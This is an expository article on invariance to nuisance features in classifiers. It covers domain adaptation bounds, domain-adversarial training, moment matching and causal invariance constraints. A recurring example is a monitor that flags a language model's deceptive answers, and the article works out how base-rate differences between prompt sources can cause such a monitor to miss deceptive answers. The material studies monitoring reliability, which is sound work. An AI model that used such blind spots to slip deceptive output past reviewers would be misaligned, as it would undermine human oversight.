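# Invariance to nuisance features in robust classifiers, and the useful signal it can remove

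## Nuisance features, domains and three meanings of invariance

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, usually by a rule learned from labelled examples. It is invariant if its output stays the same when something irrelevant about the input changes. For instance, a classifier of X-ray images should not change its output because the image came from a different machine. Researchers train classifiers for invariance because labelled examples often don't show which differences between inputs matter.

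Suppose a classifier is trained to tell computer code from prose, but every code sample in its training set is in Spanish and every prose sample is in English. Separating Spanish from English then fits the labels as well as separating code from prose. A language model fine-tuned on such data learns to separate the languages, so it classifies Spanish prose as code and English code as prose. A test set with the same pairing of language and content would not reveal the mistake, since a classifier that only detects language could score perfectly on it.

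Less contrived data sets contain weaker versions of the same problem. Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, studied classifiers meant to recognise translated text by the traces translation leaves in it, and examined evidence that they exploit the topic of the text instead. In Waterbirds, a collection of bird images, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, note that this correlation hurts performance most on the smallest subgroups, such as waterbirds on land. The training set contains a few counterexamples, but misclassifying them adds little to the average error that training typically minimises.

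### The vocabulary

The *class*, written Y, is the true category that the classifier has to identify, such as code or prose, or waterbird or landbird. A *nuisance feature* is a property of the input that is not part of the class's definition, though it may correlate with the class. Language is a nuisance feature when classifying text as code or prose, and background is one when classifying birds as waterbirds or landbirds. A *domain*, written D, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, camera, topic or prompt template. The *base rate* of a class is its share of the examples in a domain.

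In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) discuss a model that was used to screen photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance differed between clinics. Possible reasons included room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of dilating eye drops. Here each clinic is a domain, the disease is the class, and lighting is a nuisance feature. Lighting does not cause the disease, but Wang and Veitch suggest that the two could still be correlated if staff more often left the room light on for patients with poor eyesight.

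In a clinic where staff behaved this way, a bright photograph would be real, if weak, evidence of disease. A nuisance feature can therefore be informative even though it is not part of what the class means. *Class signal* is anything in the input that helps identify the class, and a nuisance feature can carry some of it. The same signal may or may not be present at another clinic.

Most classifiers of interest here work in two steps. A model turns the input X into a list of numbers, the *representation* Z, and a simple final classifier, often linear, turns Z into a prediction. *Ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses both parts to minimise average error on the pooled data from all domains. Creager and colleagues write this as minimising the expected value of a loss ℓ(Φ(x), y) over all training examples, whatever their domain, where Φ is the function that computes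 the representation. An invariance method adds a term to this objective that depends on the domain.

Two further problems differ in what data the developer has. In *domain generalisation*, the developer trains on several domains and wants the classifier to do well on one not used in training, such as a new hospital. In *domain adaptation*, the developer has labelled data from a source domain and unlabelled data from the target domain, such as images without diagnoses from the new hospital. Domain adaptation is easier in one respect, because the developer can see how the new inputs differ. In both problems, the developer has no labels from the domain where the classifier will be used.

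Both problems assume that someone has already divided the data into domains. Creager and colleagues point out that assigning examples to domains implicitly defines the variation to which the classifier should become robust. Medical records may list the device, department and hospital for every image, but the developer still has to choose which of these to use. Splitting by device exposes differences between cameras, while splitting by hospital also exposes differences between patient populations, some of which may be relevant to the disease.

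### Hiding the nuisance and ignoring it

"The classifier should be invariant to language" can mean that the representation is invariant, so that nobody could recover a passage's language from Z. It can also mean that the prediction is invariant, so that translating the passage would not change the output.

Researchers usually test the first property with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read the nuisance off the representation. If the probe does no better than guessing, they take the representation to be invariant. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) defines the second property directly. Let G(x, e) be a model that re-renders an input x as it would look in domain e. A classifier f is invariant with respect to G if f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for every domain e and almost every input x. This condition constrains the classifier's output but not its internal representation. In the paper's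 example, f would give the same label to a cluster of cells whichever hospital imaged it.

Neither property guarantees the other. Suppose the representation holds two numbers, one for content (code or prose) and one for language, and the final classifier puts zero weight on the second. A probe can recover the language perfectly, but changing the language never changes the prediction. Conversely, suppose code and prose are equally common in each language, and the representation keeps a single bit that is 1 for Spanish code and English prose and 0 for Spanish prose and English code. The bit is 1 half the time in each language, so no probe can recover the language from it. But translating a passage flips the bit, which changes the output of any classifier that relies on it.

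The reverse case is artificial, but an older experiment suggests that a failed probe can mislead in practice too. Bouvier, Hudelot and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Sentiment Analysis*, trained a text classifier to tell positive from negative reviews on Amazon and Yelp, and treated the identity of the reviewed product as the nuisance. They kept the 50 most-reviewed products in each data set and skewed the training data so that 60% to 100% of each product's reviews had the same polarity. On test data in which product and polarity were independent, accuracy fell as the skew grew, so the classifier was using the product. Yet a probe trained to predict the product from the representation was less than two percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common product.

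Bouvier and colleagues concluded that invariance of the representation, as estimated by a probe, does not guarantee invariance of the model. They attributed the weakness of this measure mainly to the large number of values the nuisance takes. The representation may have contained information about the product in a form that the probe did not detect, so the result casts at least as much doubt on the probe as on the idea of an invariant representation. The model was also a simple one that averages word vectors, so the effect may not be the same size in current language models.

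### Three formulas

Most of the theory concerns the representation, where "invariant" still has three common meanings. Wang and Veitch list all three among the goals of existing methods and note that these goals often contradict one another.

*Marginal invariance* requires the representation to have the same distribution in every domain:

P(Z | D) = P(Z)

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) formalizes this by requiring every value z to have the same probability (or density) in any two domains. The domain is then the nuisance that cannot be read from the representation, so even a perfect probe could do no better than always naming the most common domain.

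*Conditional invariance* makes the same demand separately within each class:

P(Z | Y, D) = P(Z | Y)

Conditional invariance requires deceptive answers to have the same distribution of Z whatever their source, and likewise honest answers, but the mixture of the two may vary. *Respecting Domain Relations* (2020) uses this distinction to sort earlier methods into class-agnostic and class-conditional. If each class has the same distribution of Z everywhere, any fixed final classifier misclassifies a given class at the same rate everywhere. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* points out that, for a conditionally invariant model, perfect performance on the training domains is therefore enough for good performance on new ones. This holds only if the invariance extends to the new domains, which nobody can check from the training data alone.

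*Predictive invariance* turns the conditioning around:

P(Y | Z, D) = P(Y | Z)

Predictive invariance requires a given value of the representation Z to imply the same class probabilities in every domain, so once Z is known, the domain gives no further information about the class. Creager and colleagues write the condition as an equality of averages, E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂], for every value h and every pair of training domains e₁ and e₂. This is equivalent when there are two classes coded 0 and 1. Predictive invariance concerns how strongly each value of Z indicates the class. Unlike the invariant predictions of the last few paragraphs, it does not require the output to stay the same when someone translates the passage or changes the camera.

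The same conditions appear in the literature on algorithmic fairness, with a demographic group in place of the domain and the classifier's output in place of Z. Shah's teaching slides on fair classification list them as statistical parity (marginal), equalized odds (conditional) and predictive rate parity (predictive). The mathematics applies in both fields, but the reasons for wanting each condition differ.

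None of the formulas requires the representation Z to be useful. A Z that maps every input to the same number is marginally and conditionally invariant but useless for classification. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) makes the same point about predictive invariance, and uses it to justify a second requirement, that Z be informative about the class. However, a constant Z is predictively invariant only if all domains have the same base rate, because P(Y | Z, D) is then the base rate in domain D.

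### A monitor for deceptive answers

A small example makes the differences concrete, and later sections return to it. A monitor reads a language model's answers and labels each one deceptive or honest. The answers come from two equally common sources, role-play prompts and factual questions. Of the answers to role-play prompts, 80% are deceptive; of the answers to factual questions, 20% are. The monitor has one binary *content signal*, computed from what the answer says. It agrees with the class 90% of the time, in both classes and both sources: it fires on 90% of deceptive answers and on 10% of honest ones. The figures are illustrative. For 1,000 answers from each source they give these counts:

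| Source and class | Signal fires | Signal does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, deceptive | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Role-play, honest | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Factual, deceptive | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Factual, honest | 80 | 720 | 800 |

Let Z be the content signal and D the source. The signal is conditionally invariant by construction. It fires on 90% of deceptive answers in both sources (720 of 800 in one and 180 of 200 in the other) and on 10% of honest answers in both (20 of 200 and 80 of 800).

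The signal is not marginally invariant, because it fires on 740 of the 1,000 role-play answers and 260 of the 1,000 factual ones. Somebody who saw only whether it fired could name the source correctly 74% of the time. The signal reveals the source because it tracks deception, which is more common in role-play, not because it is defective.

The signal is not predictively invariant either. When it fires, the probability of deception is 720/740, or 0.97, for a role-play answer and 180/260, or 0.69, for a factual one. This gap comes from the different starting odds of deception, which are 4 to 1 in role-play and 1 to 4 for factual questions. By Bayes' rule, a firing multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9 in either source, so they end at 36 to 1 and 9 to 4. The same gap appears when the signal does not fire, with a probability of deception of 80/260 = 0.31 in role-play and 20/740 = 0.03 in factual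 answers.

Despite the gap, a monitor that labels an answer deceptive whenever deception is more likely than not would follow the signal in both sources and be right 90% of the time. The gap matters for a monitor that passes answers to a human reviewer only when the probability of deception exceeds 0.9. If it computed that probability separately for each source, it would pass on the flagged role-play answers but none of the factual ones, so the reviewer would not see the 180 deceptive factual answers on which the signal fired.

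Adding the source to the monitor's representation makes it predictively invariant. If Z is the pair (signal, source), it already contains the source, D, so learning D again doesn't change the prediction. But this Z reveals the source completely, so it violates marginal invariance as much as a representation can, and it violates conditional invariance too. It also doesn't help the monitor judge an answer from a third source.

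No representation Z can satisfy both marginal and predictive invariance here. Shah gives the general theorem that the two are incompatible unless group and class are independent. The base rate in a domain is the average of P(Y | Z, D) over the distribution of Z in that domain. Under predictive invariance, P(Y | Z, D) is the same in every domain, and under marginal invariance, so is the distribution of Z. If both held, the base rates would have to be equal, but they are 0.8 and 0.2.

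The other two pairings are possible only in extreme cases. Suppose a signal fires on a share a of deceptive answers and a share b of honest ones, and these shares are the same in both sources, as conditional invariance requires. Its firing rate is then 0.8a + 0.2b in role-play and 0.2a + 0.8b in factual answers. Marginal invariance requires these rates to be equal, which happens only if a = b, and then the signal carries no information about deception. Conditional and predictive invariance can hold together only if the signal makes no errors. The odds of deception start out different in the two sources, and any value of Z that multiplies both by the same finite, non-zero factor leaves them different, so every value must determine the class with certainty.

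All of this comes from the difference in base rates. If half the answers in each source were deceptive, the same 90% signal would fire on half the answers in both, imply a 0.9 probability of deception in both, and satisfy all three conditions. When the base rates differ, a developer who wants to "make the monitor invariant to the prompt type" has to say which invariance they mean. Marginal invariance has attracted the most criticism because it forces errors when class and domain correlate. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) credits this argument to Zhao and colleagues (2019).

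### What an invariance can cost

An invariance term restricts which representations training may choose, which can remove class signal along with the nuisance. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proves a version of this for conditional invariance. It measures class signal by the mutual information I(Z; Y), the amount by which knowing the representation Z reduces uncertainty about the class Y. When the invariance holds exactly, requiring it across more domains cannot increase I(Z; Y) for the best available representation, and may reduce it. This is because a representation that satisfies the condition for ten domains also satisfies it for any five of them, so going from five to ten can rule out representations but cannot add any.

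*Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) defines a measure of the useful signal that invariance can remove. Its analysis uses a stricter condition than any of the three above, that the joint distribution of Z and Y be the same in every domain. (The monitor could never meet this condition, because it requires equal base rates.) The analysis compares the invariant Z with a further set of features Q and defines Δ = I(Q; Y | Z), the information about the class that Q adds to Z in the target domain. Δ is never negative, and where it is large, relaxing the invariance may lower the paper's upper bound on error in that domain. Lowering the bound does not guarantee a lower error, and a developer without labels from the target domain cannot measure Δ directly. *Respecting Domain Relations* (2020) raised the same concern, that learning invariant representations may discard useful domain-specific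 information.

Neither result shows that invariance is a mistake. The theorem about additional domains concerns how much class signal remains, and some of the lost signal may be spurious, such as a correlation between Spanish and code, which a developer should want to remove. The disagreement is over how to distinguish spurious signal from useful signal, and what to do when nobody can.

One view is that training should remove everything that identifies the domain, because a classifier cannot exploit a domain it cannot recognise. Wang and Veitch develop a second view, that training should remove only what the causal structure of the data justifies removing, so the right invariance differs from problem to problem. A third view is that the representation should keep the domain-specific signal and the developer should control how the final classifier uses it.

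## The case for removing what identifies the domain

Researchers who favor removing everything that identifies the domain rely on a theorem from domain adaptation about distances between domains, and on a separate worst-case argument.

### A bound on error in the target domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one domain will work on another. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the email of current users and then given to a new user. Let H be the set of classifiers the developer is choosing from, such as all linear ones. For every classifier h in H, they proved that

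target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d(source, target) + λ*

A further term covers the uncertainty in estimating d from a finite sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

Source error is the share of source examples that h gets wrong. The developer has those labels, so ordinary training can reduce it.

Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The distance d is twice the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs of classifiers. Whether two classifiers disagree is itself a yes-or-no rule about an input, so d measures how well such rules can tell source inputs from target inputs. It needs no class labels. To estimate a distance of this type, a developer trains a classifier to separate the two domains. If its error rate is e, the distance is about 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when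 it is always right.

The last term, λ*, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. If λ* is large, no classifier in H does well in both domains, and training on the source can't be expected to find a good one for the target. Computing λ* requires labels from the target.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½ d. They can disagree on a source example only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

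The monitor for deceptive answers illustrates how the terms behave, with role-play as the source, factual questions as the target, and the content signal as the final classifier's only input. Following the signal gives a source error of 0.10. The signal fires on 74% of role-play answers and 26% of factual ones, so d is 2 × 0.48 = 0.96. Following the signal is also the best single rule for the source and target together, so λ* is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The bound is therefore 0.10 + 0.96/2 + 0.20 = 0.78, while the true target error is 0.10.

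The bound is too loose to predict the error, but it gave researchers a reason to reduce the distance d. This distance is measured on the final classifier's inputs, which the developer can change by changing the representation Z. If Z has the same distribution in both domains (marginal invariance), then d is 0 and only source error and λ* remain. There is often reason to expect λ* to be small. Ben-David and colleagues point out, for example, that users generally agree on what is spam, even though each receives different email. When λ* is small, a classifier with low source error on a representation that hides the domain should also have low target error.

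### Domain-adversarial training

In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) turned this reasoning into a training method. Their network has three parts. An *encoder* computes the representation Z from the input. A *class head* predicts the class from Z and forms an ordinary classifier with the encoder. A *domain head* predicts from Z whether the input came from the source or the target. The domain head is a probe like those in the previous section, but it trains alongside the encoder, which changes in response to it.

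Each training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes Z for some labelled source inputs and some unlabelled target inputs.
2. The class head predicts the class of the source inputs, which gives a class loss. The target inputs have no class labels and play no part here.
3. The domain head predicts the domain of all the inputs, which gives a domain loss. The developer knows which data set each input came from, so these labels are free.
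4. Each head adjusts its own parameters to lower its own loss.
5. The encoder adjusts its parameters to lower the class loss and *raise* the domain loss.

If θ stands for the encoder's parameters and μ for the step size, the encoder's update is

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_class/∂θ − w · ∂L_domain/∂θ)

The minus sign in front of w makes the method adversarial. With a plus sign, the encoder would make the domains easier to tell apart. To implement the minus sign in standard software, the developer inserts a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the domain head. This layer passes Z forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) had already described this layer, with −w as the multiplier.

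The weight w sets the strength of removal. (Ganin and colleagues write it as λ, but it is unrelated to λ*.) At w = 0, the encoder trains as usual. As w grows, the encoder gives up more accuracy on the source classes to hide the domain. After training, the developer discards the domain head and uses the other two parts on the target.

In a small demonstration from 2015, Ganin and colleagues trained networks on two interlocking crescents of points, one per class. The target was a fresh, unlabeled sample of the same shapes, rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, while the domain-adversarial network, with w = 6, classified them all correctly. These conditions suit the method very well, because rotation doesn't change any point's class and both domains contain equal numbers of each class.

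For their guarantee to hold, Ganin and colleagues require the domain head to be at least as flexible as the class head, meaning that it can represent any rule the class head can. A more powerful probe might still recover the domain from the representation Z without violating the guarantee, because the class head could not use information that only such a probe can extract.

### Matching moments and augmenting data

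Training two heads against each other can be awkward, so other methods replace the domain head with a formula for the distance. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) uses a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two points are. With z and z′ drawn from one domain and t and t′ from the other,

MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2 E[k(z, t)]

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much the average similarity within domains exceeds the average similarity between them. For a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so adding it to the training loss encourages marginal invariance. *Correlation alignment* (CORAL) penalises only the difference between the two domains' covariance matrices. This is simpler to compute, but a penalty of zero doesn't guarantee that the representation Z contains no information about the domain, because different distributions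 can have the same covariance matrix.

*Augmentation* works on individual examples. The developer alters a training input without changing its class, for instance by brightening a retinal photograph or translating a passage, and trains on the altered copy with the same label. Some methods also penalise the distance between the representations of the original and the copy. In *Kill two birds with one stone*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a detector of AI-generated text this way, adding random noise to the numerical encoding of each text and penalising the squared distance between the clean and noisy representations. After training on scientific abstracts written by people or by ChatGPT, the detector averaged 86.10% accuracy on seven combinations of text type and generator absent from its training data, higher than the other detectors tested. The distance penalty had a weight of only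 0.01, against 0.5 for each of the two classification losses, so training on noisy copies may account for more of the gain than the penalty does.

MMD, CORAL and the domain head compare whole populations, so they penalise any difference in base rates that shows up in Z. Augmentation avoids this problem because it compares each input with an altered copy of the same class. Suppose a developer could rewrite every role-play answer as an answer to a factual question, and vice versa, without changing whether it was deceptive. Each format would then contain 2,000 answers, 1,000 of them deceptive, and the three kinds of invariance would no longer conflict. But the rewriting may be impossible, since whether an answer is deceptive can depend on the prompt.

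### Domains that training never saw

In domain generalisation, the developer has no target inputs to align with, so they align the training domains with one another. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) describes an early version of this approach. Its example is a classifier that identifies blood cell types from measurements of each cell. Each patient is a domain, and retraining for each new patient would take too long. The algorithm looks for a projection of the data that brings the patients' kernel averages together, as minimising MMD would, while keeping the information needed to predict cell type.

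Muandet and colleagues assume that P(Y | X) is the same for every patient or changes smoothly with the distribution of X. They argue that alignment is needed even if P(Y | X) is the same, because no model captures the relation between X and Y perfectly. An imperfect model can fit well where the training inputs are common and badly elsewhere, so its error changes when the mix of inputs does.

Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, extended the bound to unseen domains. They start from mixtures, which are distributions formed by drawing from the training domains in some fixed proportions. If no two training domains are further apart than ε, then no two mixtures are either. The content signal fires on 26% of answers in one source and 74% in the other, so in any mixture of the two it fires at some rate in between, and two mixtures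 can't differ by more than the sources do. Their bound for an unseen domain is

unseen error ≤ weighted average of training errors + γ + ε + labelling mismatch

γ is the distance from the unseen domain to the nearest mixture. Labelling mismatch is the average difference between the unseen domain's labelling rule and the mixture's. Albuquerque and colleagues note that most work in the area assumes one labelling rule for all domains, which makes this term zero. If the unseen domain is itself a mixture, γ is also zero. The developer can then reduce all the remaining terms by training an encoder against one domain classifier per training domain.

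The training data contain no information about γ. A clinic with a kind of camera absent from training may be far from every mixture of the known clinics, and an encoder that hides the differences between known cameras may not hide what is different about the new one. Albuquerque and colleagues recommend collecting more diverse domains, so that a new one is more likely to fall near some mixture. They suggest that augmentation helps for the same reason, and *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) repeats the point. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) describes a family of methods that align the training domains in the hope that the alignment also holds for new ones. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) still builds on the result about mixtures and adds a term for rare classes, on which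 classifiers tend to be less confident.

### The worst case

The bounds are weak when the new domain is far from the old ones, but a different argument covers that case. Suppose every input consists of content and a nuisance, and the joint distribution of content and class is the same in every domain. Suppose also that the nuisance may relate to content and class in any way once the classifier is in use.

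If a two-class predictor's answer for some piece of content changes with the nuisance, then in the worst domain every input with that content has the nuisance value that produces the wrong answer, and the predictor is wrong on all of them. The error of a predictor that ignores the nuisance depends only on the content, so it is the same in every domain. The predictor with the lowest worst-case error must therefore ignore the nuisance.

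Suppose the monitor's content signal were right only 70% of the time instead of 90%. The source of an answer would then be better evidence than the signal. The most accurate rule on the training data would label every role-play answer deceptive and every factual answer honest, and it would be right 80% of the time. If the pattern reversed after deployment, so that 20% of role-play answers and 80% of factual ones were deceptive, that rule would be right 20% of the time. A rule that used only the content signal would be right 70% of the time under either pattern. It would be ten percentage points less accurate than the source-based rule whenever the training pattern persisted.

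The argument assumes that the developer can separate nuisance from content, that the relation between content and class stays fixed, that any relation between nuisance and class is possible, and that the developer cares more about the worst domain than the average one. If the relation between content and class could change freely, no predictor would have a guarantee, since, as Albuquerque and colleagues remark, one can always construct a distribution on which a given predictor does badly. The last two assumptions are often doubtful. A developer who thought the training pattern would either persist or reverse as above, and who put the chance of it persisting above five in six, would expect higher accuracy from the rule that uses the source.

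Even with all four assumptions, the worst-case argument supports a predictor that ignores the nuisance, not a representation that hides it. Deleting the nuisance from the representation Z is still a reliable way to stop the final classifier from using it, because ordinary training tends to use anything in Z that lowers training error. But when base rates differ between sources, the content signal also reveals the source, so deleting everything that reveals the source would delete that signal too. The worst-case argument favors keeping the content signal, so it does not support marginal invariance in this case.

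### Sensitivity to changes that preserve the class

In *The Matching Principle*, Rajput (2026) argues for invariance on the grounds that ordinary training doesn't directly limit how far the representation moves when an input changes but its class doesn't. This argument doesn't depend on whether a probe can recover the domain. Rajput treats CORAL, augmentation and adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause errors) as related ways of limiting this movement, each in its own set of directions. Rajput proposes judging a method by whether the directions it penalises cover those in which inputs will vary after deployment.

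Rajput proves this for a linear model. Let Δ be a change to the input that preserves the class, and let Σ = E[ΔΔᵀ] record the directions and sizes of such changes. Training applies a penalty with matrix Σ′ and strength s, which turns an initial weight vector v into

w = (I + 2sΣ′)⁻¹ v

The remaining sensitivity is wᵀΣw. As s grows, this goes to zero for every v in the directions of variation if and only if Σ′ penalises all of those directions. When the directions are unknown, Rajput recommends penalising every direction equally. With Σ′ = I and s = 1, every weight shrinks to a third, including those that carry class signal, and the sensitivity shrinks to a ninth. But a final classifier could undo this by tripling its own weights, so the benefit depends on limiting the size of the classifier's weights, as Rajput's theorem about final classifiers does.

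The experiments support using a penalty in general better than they support matching it to the nuisance directions. Some penalty beat none on all fifteen main measures, but the type that did so varied between comparisons. In a test on clothing images with artificial noise in 16 known directions, deleting those directions raised accuracy from 39.9% to 75.8%, while deleting the wrong ones gave 44.1%. When Rajput used a training penalty instead of deletion, accuracy was 64.6% with the right directions, 61.8% with the wrong ones and 44.0% with no penalty, so most of the gain did not depend on choosing the right directions. Comparisons with rival methods were mixed. On one test, the existing method of virtual adversarial training reached 81.7% in the worst condition, against 69.2% for Rajput's penalty.

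The theory also leaves out the hardest cases. It excludes changes that alter the class, and Rajput also excludes spurious correlations between nuisance features and the class. The theory therefore supports removing sensitivity to variation that the developer already knows is harmless, which is a narrower aim than removing everything that identifies the domain.

Estimating which directions are harmless to remove is itself risky. In a follow-up paper, *When Can We Trust the Matching Principle?*, Rajput (October 2026) estimated nuisance directions in the representations of a model that recognises human activities from sensor recordings. Deleting them reduced accuracy in all six settings tested, which Rajput attributes to overlap between the nuisance and class directions. The same procedure improved accuracy in all six settings on rotated clothing images, where the nuisance was easier to isolate.

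### The joint error can grow

The most direct objection to hiding the domain concerns λ*, which Ben-David and colleagues define for a fixed input to the classifier. When an encoder learns the representation, the classifier receives Z instead of X, and λ* becomes the lowest joint error that any classifier can achieve from Z. An encoder can reduce d by discarding information, but λ* rises if that information was needed to identify the class.

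In an extreme case, the monitor's content signal is replaced with a constant, so that Z reveals nothing about the source. The distance d falls from 0.96 to 0, but λ* rises from 0.20 to 1 because either constant answer is wrong on 20% of one source and 80% of the other. The best constant answer for role-play is "deceptive", which raises source error from 0.10 to 0.20 and is wrong on 80% of factual answers. The bound rises from 0.78 to 1.20, which is too high to rule out any error rate.

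Here the rise in source error would at least give some warning. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case with no such warning, in which the encoder aligns the domains perfectly, λ* rises from 0 to 1, and a classifier with no source error is wrong on every target input. The bound for unseen domains has the same weakness, because domains that all share a labelling rule on X may not share one on Z. In both settings, the developer can watch the distance shrink during training but would need labels from the target domain to detect the rise in λ*.

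## The case for an invariance that matches the causes of the data

The monitor's content signal differed between sources only because deception was more common in one of them, so making the sources look alike discarded useful evidence. Researchers who take a causal view conclude that developers should ask why a feature differs between domains before removing it. For example, training should remove a difference between two clinics' photographs if it arises because one clinic leaves its lights on, but keep it if it arises because one clinic has more patients with damaged retinas.

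### Features that would not have changed

A common way to test a text classifier is to change one detail of the input and see whether the prediction changes. Replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food", for example, should not change the predicted sentiment of a review. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this kind of test into a definition. Let N be the nuisance, and let X(n) be the input that would have existed if N had taken the value n and everything else had stayed the same. A function g of the input is *counterfactually invariant* to N if

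g(X(n)) = g(X(n′)) for all values n and n′

except in cases with probability zero. If N is the lighting at an eye clinic, X(n) and X(n′) are photographs of the same eye in a bright and a dim room. The photograph's average brightness is not counterfactually invariant. The presence of a damaged blood vessel is, as long as the lighting doesn't hide it.

A counterfactually invariant feature can still help predict the domain. For example, damaged vessels help predict the clinic if one clinic has more diabetic patients. Marginal invariance would penalise a classifier for using them, even though their use is consistent with counterfactual invariance.

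The clinic took only one photograph of each eye, so nobody can check from ordinary data whether a classifier meets the definition. Researchers instead derive statistical conditions that every counterfactually invariant function must satisfy, and train the classifier to satisfy them. The right condition depends on the causal relationships among the class, the nuisance and the input.

### Three structures and the constraint that fits each

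Wang and Veitch derive these conditions for a developer who knows which domain each example came from but cannot observe the nuisance, or even name it. They assume that N affects the input but not the class. N and Y are correlated because both depend on an unobserved variable U, and only the distribution of U changes between domains:

P_d(X, Y) = ∫ P₀(X, Y | U) P_d(U) dU

Here P_d is the distribution in domain d, and P₀ is the same in every domain. At the eye clinics, U could be a patient's age, which might affect both the risk of disease and whether staff leave the light on.

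Let C be the part of the input that N does not affect. Wang and Veitch prove that their assumptions allow only three families of causal structure, and that a different distribution involving C stays fixed in each family.

| Structure | Example | What is the same in every domain | Constraint that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Eye disease from a retinal photograph | Distribution of C within each class | Conditional invariance |
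| Confounded outcome | Helpfulness of a review from its text | Distribution of C | Marginal invariance |
| Confounded descendant | Disease from a set of medical tests | Class probabilities given C | Predictive invariance |

Classifying the retinal photographs is an *anti-causal* problem because the classifier predicts a cause (the disease) from its effect (the image). Patients with the disease are equally likely to have damaged vessels at every clinic, so the distribution of C within each class is fixed. But the share of patients with the disease can vary between clinics, which changes both the overall distribution of C and the probability of each class given C.

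In the *confounded outcome* structure, C affects the class, and U also affects the class directly. Wang and Veitch's example is predicting whether a reader will judge a product review helpful, where the nuisance is how upbeat the writer is. People who engage with book reviews may be more upbeat than people who engage with electronics reviews, and upbeat people may be quicker to call a review helpful. U therefore affects the nuisance and the votes but not C, so C has the same distribution for every type of product. This is a strong assumption, since reviews of books and electronics differ in much more than mood.

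In the *confounded descendant* structure, U affects the class only through C. For example, a hospital might predict a disease from many tests, with patient demographics as the nuisance. Some tests reflect the causes of the disease, which make up C, and others reflect its effects. Hospitals may differ in how many patients have a given risk factor, but patients with that factor have the same probability of disease at every hospital. The invariant classifier uses only the causes.

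The monitor for deceptive answers could fit the anti-causal structure. Suppose the prompt affects both how often a model deceives and the style of its answers, while a decision to deceive affects what an answer says. The prompt then corresponds to U, and style is the nuisance. The content signal exactly satisfies conditional invariance, the constraint that matches this structure, but it violates marginal invariance.

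Each constraint is weaker than counterfactual invariance. If staff left the light on equally often at every training clinic for patients with the disease, and likewise for patients without it, brightness would satisfy conditional invariance. Training need not remove it, and the classifier could then fail at a clinic with different habits. Choosing the wrong constraint is worse, because it can prevent the classifier from using features it should use. Wang and Veitch warn that it may even increase reliance on the nuisance.

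### Aligning the domains within each class

The constraint for anti-causal data leads to *conditional alignment*. The developer measures the distance between domains separately for each class and penalises the sum. With two domains and maximum mean discrepancy as the distance, the penalty is

Σ_y MMD(P(Z | Y = y, D = 1), P(Z | Y = y, D = 2))

Aligning domains within each class compares deceptive role-play answers with deceptive factual answers, and honest with honest, so a difference in the rate of deception between domains doesn't affect the comparison. This requires class labels in each aligned domain. In domain adaptation the target domain has no labels, so the developer would have to guess them.

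In 2021, Veitch and colleagues tested a version of this penalty that replaced the domain with an observed nuisance and Z with the classifier's prediction. They fine-tuned the language model BERT to predict the scores of Amazon clothing reviews. As an artificial nuisance, they altered the words "the" and "a" in some reviews (changing "the" to "thexxxxx", for instance) and made the alteration correlate with the score. They could then switch the alteration in any review and check whether the prediction changed. The conditional penalty reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% for the best result with a marginal penalty. Marginal penalties strong enough to help also reduced accuracy.

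They next treated a review's sentiment as the nuisance and tested sensitivity to it by swapping positive and negative adjectives. One task was to predict whether a product had the category tag "Clothing", which is anti-causal because the product affects the text. The marginal penalty made these predictions more sensitive to the swaps. The other task was to predict helpfulness votes, which readers cast after reading the text. The marginal penalty was the right one for this task, and it made accuracy more stable when the correlation between sentiment and votes changed. Without a penalty, the classifier did worse than chance on the test set where that correlation was most strongly reversed.

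A third test used a nuisance that was already in the data. In the MNLI task, a classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "not" are much more common in contradictions. A conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of class and negation but slightly reduced overall accuracy. A marginal penalty did not help. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the classifier gave the same answer to every input.

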